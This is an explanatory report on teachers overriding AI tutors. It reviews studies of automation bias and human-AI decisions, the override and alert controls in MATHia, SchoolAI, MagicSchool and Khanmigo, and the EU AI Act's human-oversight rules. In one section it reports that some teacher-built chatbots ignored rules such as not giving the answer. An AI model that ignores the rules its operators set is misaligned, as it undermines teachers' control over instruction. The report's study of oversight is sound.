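Whether overrides appear to help also depends on the comparison. Suppose the teacher who falls to 82 would get only 75 right without the software. A study comparing teachers with and without AI help would then find a gain of seven, even though the overrides lowered the number right by six. University of Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026) describes a randomised trial of *FeedbackWriter*, an essay-grading tool, in an economics course with 354 students, in which 11 teaching assistants could adopt, edit or discard the AI's feedback. Finding that AI help improves feedback is useful, but judging the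 assistants' edits would require comparing them with the AI's original drafts.

### Judging praise with GPT-4's help

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared people who had AI help with the AI working alone. They asked 95 people to judge whether tutors had praised a student well. Under the study's guidelines, good praise is specific and credits effort rather than ability, so "good job" is not enough.

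The study used 216 responses that tutors had written to an imaginary student in a training exercise. Two senior tutors labelled each response as effective or ineffective, and a learning scientist settled their disagreements. GPT-4 matched these labels 88% of the time. For the experiment, the researchers chose examples so that GPT-4's labels were right exactly 80% of the time.

The participants were 47 trained tutors, with an average age of 22, and 48 people recruited through the website Prolific, with an average age of 39. All read the guidelines and then judged 20 responses under each of five conditions: no AI, GPT-4's verdict, the verdict and a written reason, the verdict and highlighted phrases, and all three. The researchers made sure the first five verdicts were right, so that early mistakes would not put people off.

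Without AI, the tutors judged 69.6% of responses correctly and the Prolific participants 71.4%. For the other conditions, the table converts the published error rates into the number of verdicts corrected and spoiled per 100, given that GPT-4 alone got 80 right. Rounding explains the small discrepancies.

| What GPT-4 provided | Tutors: corrected | Tutors: spoiled | Tutors: total right | Prolific: corrected | Prolific: spoiled | Prolific: total right |
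|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 6.8 | 16.5 | 70.3 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 74.2 |
| Verdict and reason | 5.0 | 12.5 | 72.6 | 4.1 | 9.2 | 74.8 |
| Verdict and highlighting | 6.9 | 16.2 | 70.7 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 76.2 |
| All three | 5.6 | 12.8 | 72.9 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 76.8 |

People did somewhat better with GPT-4 than without it, but both the tutors and the Prolific participants would have done better still by accepting all of its verdicts. The tutors corrected more of GPT-4's mistakes than the Prolific participants did, but they also changed many more of its correct verdicts to wrong ones.

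Written reasons made people more likely to accept GPT-4's verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. Highlighting had no significant effect on whether people accepted right or wrong verdicts. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, but both increased the time people spent on a response, from about 6 or 7 seconds with only the verdict to 10 to 13 seconds.

In every row of the table, for both groups, only 29% to 34% of overrides were right. The explanations changed how many verdicts people overrode but hardly changed how well they chose which ones to override. Holstein and Aleven cite an experiment in which people who saw more of a model's workings became less able to notice and correct its errors, apparently because they had too much to take in.

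The experiment is weaker evidence that expertise itself does harm. The tutors scored lower overall, but the researchers found no significant difference in how much the two groups gained from AI help. The groups also differed in age and in how the researchers recruited them. The researchers counted an answer as right if it agreed with three experts' labels, which a trained tutor could reasonably dispute in some cases.

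The participants were also judging text about a fictional student, so they had no information about the student that GPT-4 lacked. A real tutor might know that one student is embarrassed by praise and another hasn't been praised for weeks. The findings therefore apply reasonably well to checking an AI's verdict on a piece of writing, but poorly to overriding its choice of partner for a student.

### What a teacher knows and the software doesn't

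Two older studies from outside education had opposite results, and a likely reason is that the people in them had different information. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 lay people to predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again or miss their court date if released before trial. On a scale where a perfect score is 1, people averaged 0.756 alone and 0.786 when they could see a risk tool's prediction. The tool alone scored 0.807. Participants saw only the facts the tool had used, plus the defendant's race and gender.

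*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied hotline workers who decided which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk scores. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15 out of 20, the workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only around 30% of the others. They knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, which still contained the correct information. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and the researchers wondered whether newer workers would do as well.

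Teachers are like the hotline workers when they know something about a student that the software doesn't. If they overrule the tutor after looking at the same skill bars, they are closer to Green and Chen's participants, though with much more training. The table lists the kinds of knowledge that could justify an override and what it would take to give the software that knowledge.

| What the teacher knows | Possible override | Could the software know it? | Cost of recording it |
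|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for the class, such as a test on Friday | Move everyone to the unit on graphs | Yes, from a calendar | A few minutes of the teacher's time |
| Friendships and quarrels | Choose a different partner | Partly, from a list of pairs to avoid | A written record of who dislikes whom, which soon goes out of date |
| A student's mood | Offer an easier task or a break | Only by asking, or by guessing from behaviour or a camera | Students find such guesses intrusive |
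| Home, such as a death in the family | Postpone a quiz | Yes, if someone enters it | Sensitive information about a child, which other people may later read |

Plans for the class are the easiest to record. Holstein and Aleven note that AI tutors don't usually coordinate with teachers about the order and pace of topics, so the software's choices can conflict with the teacher's plans. A calendar would make many of the resulting overrides unnecessary. Past performance is also easy to record, and Eedi is testing in its second trial whether this information makes an AI tutor more effective.

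When the reason for an override is private, the teacher could record only the instruction. For the break-up that a teacher using Lumilo discovered, the software needed only a record that the student had the day off. This protects the student's privacy, but the software can't learn from the case or apply it to anyone else.

Education Week (2026) reports on research by Mei Tan and Lena Phalen in which information about a student's race, disability, achievement level or motivation could significantly change an AI writing tool's feedback. A teacher who enters "not very motivated", hoping for more encouragement, might also get less demanding feedback for that student.

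There are good reasons to leave some knowledge with the teacher instead of giving it to the software, so the software will make some avoidable mistakes. This supports letting teachers override it, but mainly when they use that knowledge. Before overriding, a teacher can usefully ask, "What do I know that the tutor doesn't?" Teachers can also be right without extra knowledge if they interpret a student's errors better than the tutor does.

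### Bias in teachers' discretion

An override can also introduce prejudice into a decision. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants raised the tool's risk estimate in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Race had no significant association with these increases once the researchers accounted for other characteristics. Participants were reacting to details such as earlier arrests, which were more common among the Black defendants and already included in the tool's estimate.

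Teachers could make the same mistake without considering race. If a tutor's estimate already reflects a student's poor results last term, a teacher who lowers the difficulty because of those results counts them twice. Students who start behind would then get easier work than either the tutor's estimate or the teacher's judgement alone would justify.

Taking away the override would not remove bias, however, because the software may be biased too. The hotline study also offers some evidence that discretion need not increase inequality. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that the workers' use of the tool had widened racial gaps in who was investigated, and the workers' handling of the highest-risk cases did not appear to vary with neighbourhood poverty. But the workers were trained and needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss those cases, while a teacher can usually override a tutor without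 approval.

The evidence on teachers is still to come. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, a registered trial, each teacher marks one real piece of student work. The researchers vary the student's name and whether the teacher has AI help, to test whether the help narrows or widens differences in marks between names. The registration gives no results.

In the meantime, a school could check whether teachers move some groups of students to easier work more often than others with similar estimates. It would have to combine records from many classes, because if one teacher moves four of twelve boys and two of twelve girls, the difference could easily be chance.

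### Deference to the system

A teacher can also fail to override a plainly wrong suggestion. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were right, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was too harsh for some teachers' exercises, which had four right answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the rest, which had one right answer and deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had given the grade. The teachers then entered their own grades.

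A teacher who left the 5 unchanged ended up 3 points from the fair grade. When teachers saw a harsh grade, their own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given the harsh one, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. Goulas and colleagues put the effect of the AI label at 22%, based on a regression estimate of 0.3 points, but the simple difference between the averages is 0.2 points, or 14%. When teachers saw a lenient grade, the label made no significant difference.

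So teachers deferred more to a strict AI than to a strict colleague, but in both cases they left much of the error uncorrected, even though the answers were already marked for them. Telling teachers to be wary of AI would address only their extra deference to it, which is the smaller part of the problem.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. According to Goulas and colleagues, more than half of the effect came from teachers seeing the AI as capable and responsible. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because on average teachers rated the AI lower than a colleague on such qualities.

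The teachers had little at stake. They completed a short online survey about a student they didn't know, in return for a half-euro donation to charity. Every grade they saw was wrong, so the experiment measures how well they corrected mistakes but cannot show how many correct grades they would have changed to wrong ones.

People may take more care in their real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and the bias was much weaker in other studies that did the same. Most of the strong evidence for the bias came from online workers or from experts doing unfamiliar tasks. This is reassuring about teachers who know their students, but the Greek teachers were also experts doing a familiar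 kind of task.

When people don't know that an AI wrote something, they may respond to its quality. In *AI, Expert or Peer?*, a 2025 experiment, 273 trainee teachers each received feedback on a mathematics learning goal from an expert, a fellow student or a language model, and then revised the goal. They were poor at guessing the source, and they rated the AI's feedback higher when they thought a person had written it. But how much of the feedback they used depended only on its quality, not on who they thought had written it, and they used the AI's feedback most. This is encouraging about their judgement of feedback, but revising a learning goal is a different task from supervising a tutor.

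A designer can also make overriding easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Pair-Up avoids this problem, but teachers who had to justify every override in writing would probably make fewer overrides, including fewer good ones.

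Another common proposal is to make teachers decide before they see the AI's suggestion. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested this with 59 trainee teachers, who predicted students' final grades from details such as earlier grades, absences and study time. Half saw the AI's prediction first. The others made their own prediction, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs. The order made no significant difference to accuracy, and those who made their own prediction first were less confident.

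In both groups, predictions were further from the real grade when participants disagreed with the AI. Some students may have been harder to predict, so this doesn't prove that the disagreements caused the errors. But the trainees, like the people judging praise, had no private knowledge of the students, and nothing in the study suggests that deciding first can make up for that.

The Greek study's researchers are developing training in how to oversee AI. "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong," one of them, Rigissa Megalokonomou, told Monash Business School. Such training should also include cases where the AI is right, because teachers who practise only on its mistakes could learn to override more often without learning when to do so.

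A registered trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, compares teachers who get no AI grade, a suggested grade, or the same grade with a short reason and details of the task. The registration gives no results. If the results match those of the experiment on praise, reasons will make teachers accept more of the AI's grades, and the benefit will depend on how often those grades are right.

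### Overriding from habit

Teachers might also override in the same way regardless of what the software suggests. The best records of this come from a large trial of Cognitive Tutor, an algebra program that grew out of the Pittsburgh tutors. The program normally kept students on a section until they had mastered its skills or run out of problems, but a teacher could move a student to another section at any time. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (2018) analyses two years of these decisions in several US states.

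Overrides were rare. Teachers moved students out of about 1% of the sections they worked on in the first year and 2% in the second. If teachers had mostly been acting on lasting knowledge about particular students, some students should have been moved much more often than their classmates. But differences between students explained only 3% of the variation in the first year and 1% in the second, while differences between schools explained 30% and 43%. (A one-off reason, such as a bad week, would not show up in the figure for students.)

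The overrides followed three patterns, which varied by state and year:

- Some teachers moved students who had fallen behind. In about 40% of cases, at least three-quarters of the class had already finished the section.
- Some moved many students out of the same section on the same day, especially in Texas in the second year.
- Some moved nearly everyone who started a particular section, as happened in Michigan that year.

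Students whom teachers had moved at least once scored about 0.15 standard deviations lower on the final test than classmates with similar earlier scores and backgrounds. That gap is about three-quarters the size of the benefit the trial found for the whole program in its second year. It is consistent with the idea that students learn less when they skip ahead before mastering a skill.

But nobody randomly chose which students to move, and teachers may have picked those who were already struggling in ways the first test missed. A hidden difference as important as the first test's scores could mean the true effect was anywhere from almost zero to about twice the estimate. The estimate also varied widely between classrooms, and in some, the moved students did better than expected.

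A repeated override can be deliberate. A teacher may move the whole class to linear equations because a state examination is coming, and overrides were more common in the second half of the year. The program's clear benefit also came in the second year, when schools followed the designers' sequence less closely, so departing from that sequence did not prevent the program from working.

If a teacher always moves students past the same section, the school can treat this as a choice about the course. It could remove the section for some classes, keep it for others and compare their results. The teacher would no longer have to move students past it one by one, and the remaining overrides would be more likely to concern individual students.

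Some poor overrides may also be worth accepting if they keep teachers using the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied on an algorithm less after seeing it make mistakes, but giving them some control over it countered this reaction. In the earlier example, the teacher who overrides badly gets 82 decisions right instead of 88. If the same teacher stopped using a tutor that allowed no overrides, the number would fall to 75.

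## What can teachers override in today's products, and what does the law require?

A teacher who knows something the tutor doesn't can act on it only if the product lets them do so in time to help the student. Teachers can control an AI tutor through its settings before a lesson, by acting on flags during it, and by reading its records afterwards. The makers of four products used in schools describe these controls on their help pages. MATHia is the adaptive mathematics program whose lesson records Jin and colleagues analysed. SchoolAI, MagicSchool and Khanmigo use language models to chat with students.

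### During the lesson

The table compares three of the products. Khanmigo's flags resemble MagicSchool's but go to different people.

| Product | What triggers a flag | What the teacher can do | If the teacher does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATHia | Long pauses, many errors or hints, signs that the student won't master the current skills | Help in person, or move the student to another part of the course | The student practises up to a fixed limit, then moves on without mastery |
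| SchoolAI | Wording that suggests struggle or frustration; safety concerns | Read, pause or end the student's chat | The chat continues |
| MagicSchool | Safety concerns, misconduct, off-topic use | Read the chat and follow up with the student | The chat can continue, even if the district blocks the message |

MATHia's flags are the most closely tied to learning. Its live dashboard marks a student as idle after five minutes without activity, according to Carnegie Learning's *LiveLab Overview*. Jin and colleagues used a two-minute limit, so teachers may have seen no idle flag for some students whom the researchers labelled idle.

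Carnegie Learning's *At-Risk Student Alert In LiveLab* describes a more specific warning, a life-preserver icon beside the student's name. MATHia divides its course into workspaces, each a set of problems on a few skills. At a certain point in a workspace, the software compares the student's estimated skill with a threshold based on earlier students' records. For example, a student on the fifth problem may not have mastered a skill that most students have by then. The teacher can look up which skills the student is struggling with and go over to help.

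If nobody steps in to help, the student gets more problems. According to Carnegie Learning's *Understanding Mastery and Concept Builder Workspaces in MATHia*, students leave a workspace when they master all its skills or reach a maximum number of problems. In the second case, the software records the workspace as "Not Mastered". Carnegie Learning's documentation for researchers (2021) sometimes calls this a "promotion". The limit keeps students from practicing indefinitely without mastering the skills, but a student whose teacher ignores the flag may start the next topic without the skills it needs.

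A teacher can override MATHia's sequence by picking a new workspace for the student, who has to log out before the change and log back in afterwards. Carnegie Learning's *How do I change a students placement in MATHia?* advises against moving students forward unless it is "absolutely needed" or the student is about to disengage completely. This advice fits tentative evidence on students whom teachers moved in Cognitive Tutor, MATHia's predecessor. Changing a student's placement doesn't correct a bad hint, so a teacher who disagrees with one has to talk to the student.

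SchoolAI's dashboard rates students against the lesson's goals in colours, from blue for "Excelling" to red for "Beginning". SchoolAI's *Your Guide to Mission Control* also describes AI-generated labels such as "Frustrated" and "Struggling", the second of which can mean repeated wrong answers. The software bases these labels strictly on what the student writes in the chat, so it has little evidence about a student who is stuck and writes nothing, like many in the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo. The students who wanted a tutor to ask before reporting their emotions would probably object to seeing "Frustrated" beside their names.

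Separate alerts cover self-harm, violence and inappropriate content. SchoolAI's *Student Safety* describes them as intentionally cautious, so some will be false alarms. It leaves "the final call" to the teacher, who can pause or end one student's session. Until the teacher does so, SchoolAI keeps replying and encourages the student to talk to a trusted adult.

MagicSchool's alerts mainly cover safety and conduct. The company's *Student Moderations* lists red alerts for risks such as self-harm and yellow ones for matters a teacher can review later, including requests for the AI to complete an assignment. Frustration about an assignment triggers neither. This keeps the number of alerts down, but a student struggling with fractions may go unflagged until they ask the AI for the answer, and the teacher then gets an alert about misconduct. For each kind of message, the district decides whether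 the software blocks it or only flags it. If the software blocks a message, the student sees a notice written by the district and can keep chatting.

Khanmigo's alerts can fail to reach the adult best placed to act on them. According to Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?*, alerts about assigned work go to the teacher who assigned it, and other alerts go to the primary teachers of all the student's district-synced classes. Co-teachers get none, even if they are with the student at the time. Emails to administrators clearly mark serious cases, but alerts to teachers all have the same format. Khan Academy acknowledges that the system sometimes flags appropriate messages, so after several false alarms, a teacher may be slow to open an urgent alert that looks like the others.

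### After the lesson

Records let a teacher find problems that nobody noticed in class. SchoolAI's dashboard stays available after a session ends, and dismissed alerts remain in the chat history. Colleague AI, the platform in the Washington state pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, saves students' conversations with its tutor and summarises them for the teacher. Its separate tool for class discussions also lets teachers join a conversation in progress.

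Few teachers want to read every chat. *Will It Teach as Intended?* reports on workshops with 27 US middle-school teachers in summer 2026. The teachers preferred summaries, with the full history available when something had gone wrong. One said that "the flag...would be our go-to" instead of checking each student individually.

When students use these tools for homework, teachers may not be able to intervene until after the session. If a teacher leaves a MagicSchool room open, students can use it at any hour, and the teacher may not see an alert sent at night until the next morning. SchoolAI lets some customers limit the hours when students can use its chat assistant, so that staff are available to monitor alerts.

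### Before the lesson

Teachers can give a chatbot an instruction in advance, such as "don't give the answer". The instruction applies to thirty students at once and takes none of the teacher's time in class, but it works only if the chatbot follows it.

The 27 teachers in *Will It Teach as Intended?* had about an hour to build and test chatbots for science or computing lessons. They described each chatbot's purpose and rules in their own words and could choose among six language models. Most used the purpose to set a task or topic and the rules to describe how the chatbot should teach. After checking its scores against their own on a sample, the researchers used another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to score the chatbots' replies.

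| What the researchers checked | Chatbots that passed, of 27 |
|---|---|
| Answered the teacher's message | 24 (88.9%) |
| Kept to the chosen character and tone | 22 (81.5%) |
| Followed the rules | 19 (70.4%) |
| Served the stated purpose | 16 (59.3%) |

A chatbot could therefore be friendly and responsive without teaching as its author wanted. One teacher told a chatbot not to give the answer, and found that one model followed the instruction and another didn't. A school that switches models could undo the effect of a teacher's settings without changing them.

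The figure for purpose may understate the chatbots' performance. A reply had to cover the entire stated purpose to get the top score, but a good answer to one question about evaporation needn't cover a whole unit on the water cycle. The 70.4% for rules comes from only 27 chatbots, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 84%. The messages came from teachers testing their own work, and students who want the answer may push much harder against the rules.

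A second approach replaces written rules with sliders. Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, used activation steering, which alters a language model's internal calculations as it writes, without retraining it or changing its instructions. For each teaching move, such as giving a hint, they found a direction in the model's internal state that made the move more likely. They did this by having the model write many replies, having a second model label the move in each, and adjusting the direction to favour the right ones. While the tutor is writing, the software changes its state at several layers:

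h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original state, v is the direction for the chosen move and α is its strength. A slider set to 100% gives an α of 1.5. At that strength, the tutor made the intended move in 81% to 89% of replies in tests on three sets of tutoring conversations. Above a strength of 2, its replies quickly became less relevant and less fluent.

Thirty teachers then used six sliders to steer a mathematics tutor's conversations with a simulated student. They often chose hints, and gave more direct explanations when the student was passive or unsure. Afterwards, 22 preferred their steered conversation, 3 preferred one generated with the sliders off, and 5 had no preference. But the teachers could adjust the sliders and regenerate the conversation until they were satisfied, and the researchers compared that final version with a single unsteered one. Some teachers would probably have preferred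 the best of several attempts even if the sliders had no effect.

The sliders also stay fixed throughout a conversation unless the teacher changes them. A setting that suits a stuck student can annoy the same student five minutes later, as LearnLM's supervisors found when the tutor kept asking questions for too long. Fawzi and colleagues suggest software that would adjust the moves as the student progresses, which would give the system back some control.

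Teachers can also prepare the tasks themselves. Walkington, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?*, recorded seven US teachers using ChatGPT to rewrite mathematics problems around their students' interests. The teachers produced 143 problems, averaging 3.9 prompts and about four minutes per problem. At that rate, one alternative version of a ten-problem assignment would take 40 minutes. The researchers had hoped for four versions, which would take 2 hours and 40 minutes, but soon found this unworkable. A separate version for each of thirty students would take 20 hours.

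The study itself may have added some of that time, because the teachers explained their choices to two researchers as they worked. The conversation averaged 210 words per problem, which takes over a minute to say aloud. The teachers also used GPT-4o, an old model, and a newer one might need fewer corrections.

Before students saw the problems, the teachers corrected one that involved half a coin and objected to one that tracked a person's weight. Only 9 of their 415 follow-up prompts dealt with inappropriate or biased content, while 92 made numbers or quantities more realistic. Students still rated the problems only about 2.5 out of 5 for interest, often because they didn't care for the singer or game. Without a comparison to the original problems, the ratings don't show whether the rewriting helped.

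Software could match problems to each student's interests with far less effort if students entered those interests directly. Walkington and colleagues mention a compromise in which the AI writes problems from students' suggestions and teachers review them. Reviewing should take less than four minutes a problem, but teachers would still have to check 300 problems for a full set for thirty students, so they would probably need the software to flag which ones to check here too.

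### When the EU treats a tutor as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight, among other things, for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current wording of point 3 of Annex III, which lists four educational uses: deciding on admission or assigning students to institutions; evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer the student's learning; assessing what level of education someone should receive; and detecting prohibited behaviour in tests.

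This last part describes much of what an adaptive tutor does. MATHia estimates a student's skills and uses them to choose problems, so a version sold in the EU would seem to fit the wording closely. SchoolAI's colour ratings also evaluate learning. A chatbot that only answers questions about the water cycle fits less clearly, because it may not evaluate the student at all. Whether the wording covers a product depends on the purpose its maker intends, so it could cover one of two similar chatbots and not the other.

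The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect" on the classification because it doesn't change the system's purpose. A tutor could therefore still be high-risk even if a teacher must approve every mastery estimate. The Commission would also treat linked components as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a company couldn't avoid the rules by putting the chat, the skill estimates and the choice of tasks in separate modules. The guidelines are a consultation draft, and the details may change.

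Systems that pose no significant risk are exempt, such as those that only do a narrow procedural task, prepare for a human assessment or improve work that a person has already finished. Software that sorts homework files by class might qualify. A system that profiles people never qualifies. In EU law, profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour or interests. It would be hard to argue that a tutor that keeps a detailed model of each student does not do this.

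The Act already bans AI that infers students' emotions from biometric data, such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. A camera that detects frustration to choose the next hint would therefore be illegal in an EU school. The ban doesn't cover an emotion flag based only on what a student types.

The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to delay them, partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. The National Law Review and the Slovenian regulator AKOS both give 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses in Annex III, which include education.

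The same regulation weakened a duty that matters for overrides. Organisations that supply or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. A school could meet the new duty with a short course, even if teachers still couldn't spot a wrong grade afterwards.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Makers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

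- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

For an AI tutor, this would mean a teacher could reject a mastery estimate, reverse a placement and halt a session. The Act doesn't require the teacher to approve each message first. A separate article requires schools that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

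The requirement on automation bias is limited because it concerns only awareness. The teachers in the Greek grading experiment might well have agreed that AI can be wrong, yet they left its harsh grades largely uncorrected. A dashboard warning could help a maker show compliance without changing how often teachers accept bad suggestions. Testing the product with deliberate mistakes and counting how many of them teachers catch would be better evidence.

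Other official guidance is less specific about overrides. The European Commission's revised advice for teachers and school leaders covers human oversight but isn't binding, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*. In January 2025, England's Department for Education published safety expectations for generative AI products, under which suppliers should alert a supervisor when students seek harmful content or disclose something that raises a safeguarding concern. These alerts resemble those in MagicSchool and Khanmigo, and do little for a student who is stuck but doesn't say so. In July 2025, the US Department of Education wrote to schools and other recipients of federal grants that AI should assist teachers and tutors without replacing them. This supports giving teachers the final say but doesn't specify what a product must let them change.

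### Controls that work too late

A product could have every control in Article 14 and still leave the teacher unable to help in time. A teacher has to know about a problem before using a stop button, and SchoolAI notes that teachers are often away from their desks while students use its product. An email alert can reach a teacher's phone, but a teacher explaining something to another student may not look at it.

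Suppose a student stops working during a 35-minute lesson. MATHia flags the student as idle after five minutes. If the teacher then needs three minutes to finish with someone else, and two to change the student's placement and have them log back in, the override takes effect after ten minutes. The teacher could reverse the software's decision, as Article 14 requires, but the student has lost more than a quarter of the lesson.

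A regulator could answer that Article 14 already rules out such oversight, because it requires oversight to be effective while the system is in use. On that reading, a tutor would probably not comply if teachers could only comment on chats afterwards, like the reviewers in the German statistics course. But the article sets no time limit, and what is "appropriate and proportionate" for a classroom is debatable. The delayed technical standards could settle this, for example by requiring makers to measure how long an override takes to reach the student.

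Without waiting for the standards, a school could use a trial to record when a problem began, when the flag appeared, when the teacher responded and when the student's work changed. If most of the delay comes before the flag, the maker needs to improve the detector. If most of it comes after, the school may need fewer flags, a second adult in the room or a tutor that pauses until someone arrives.

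Even a fast override comes too late if a student has already read a wrong explanation. To prevent that, teachers would have to approve explanations before students see them, or the tutor would have to refer uncertain cases to the teacher.
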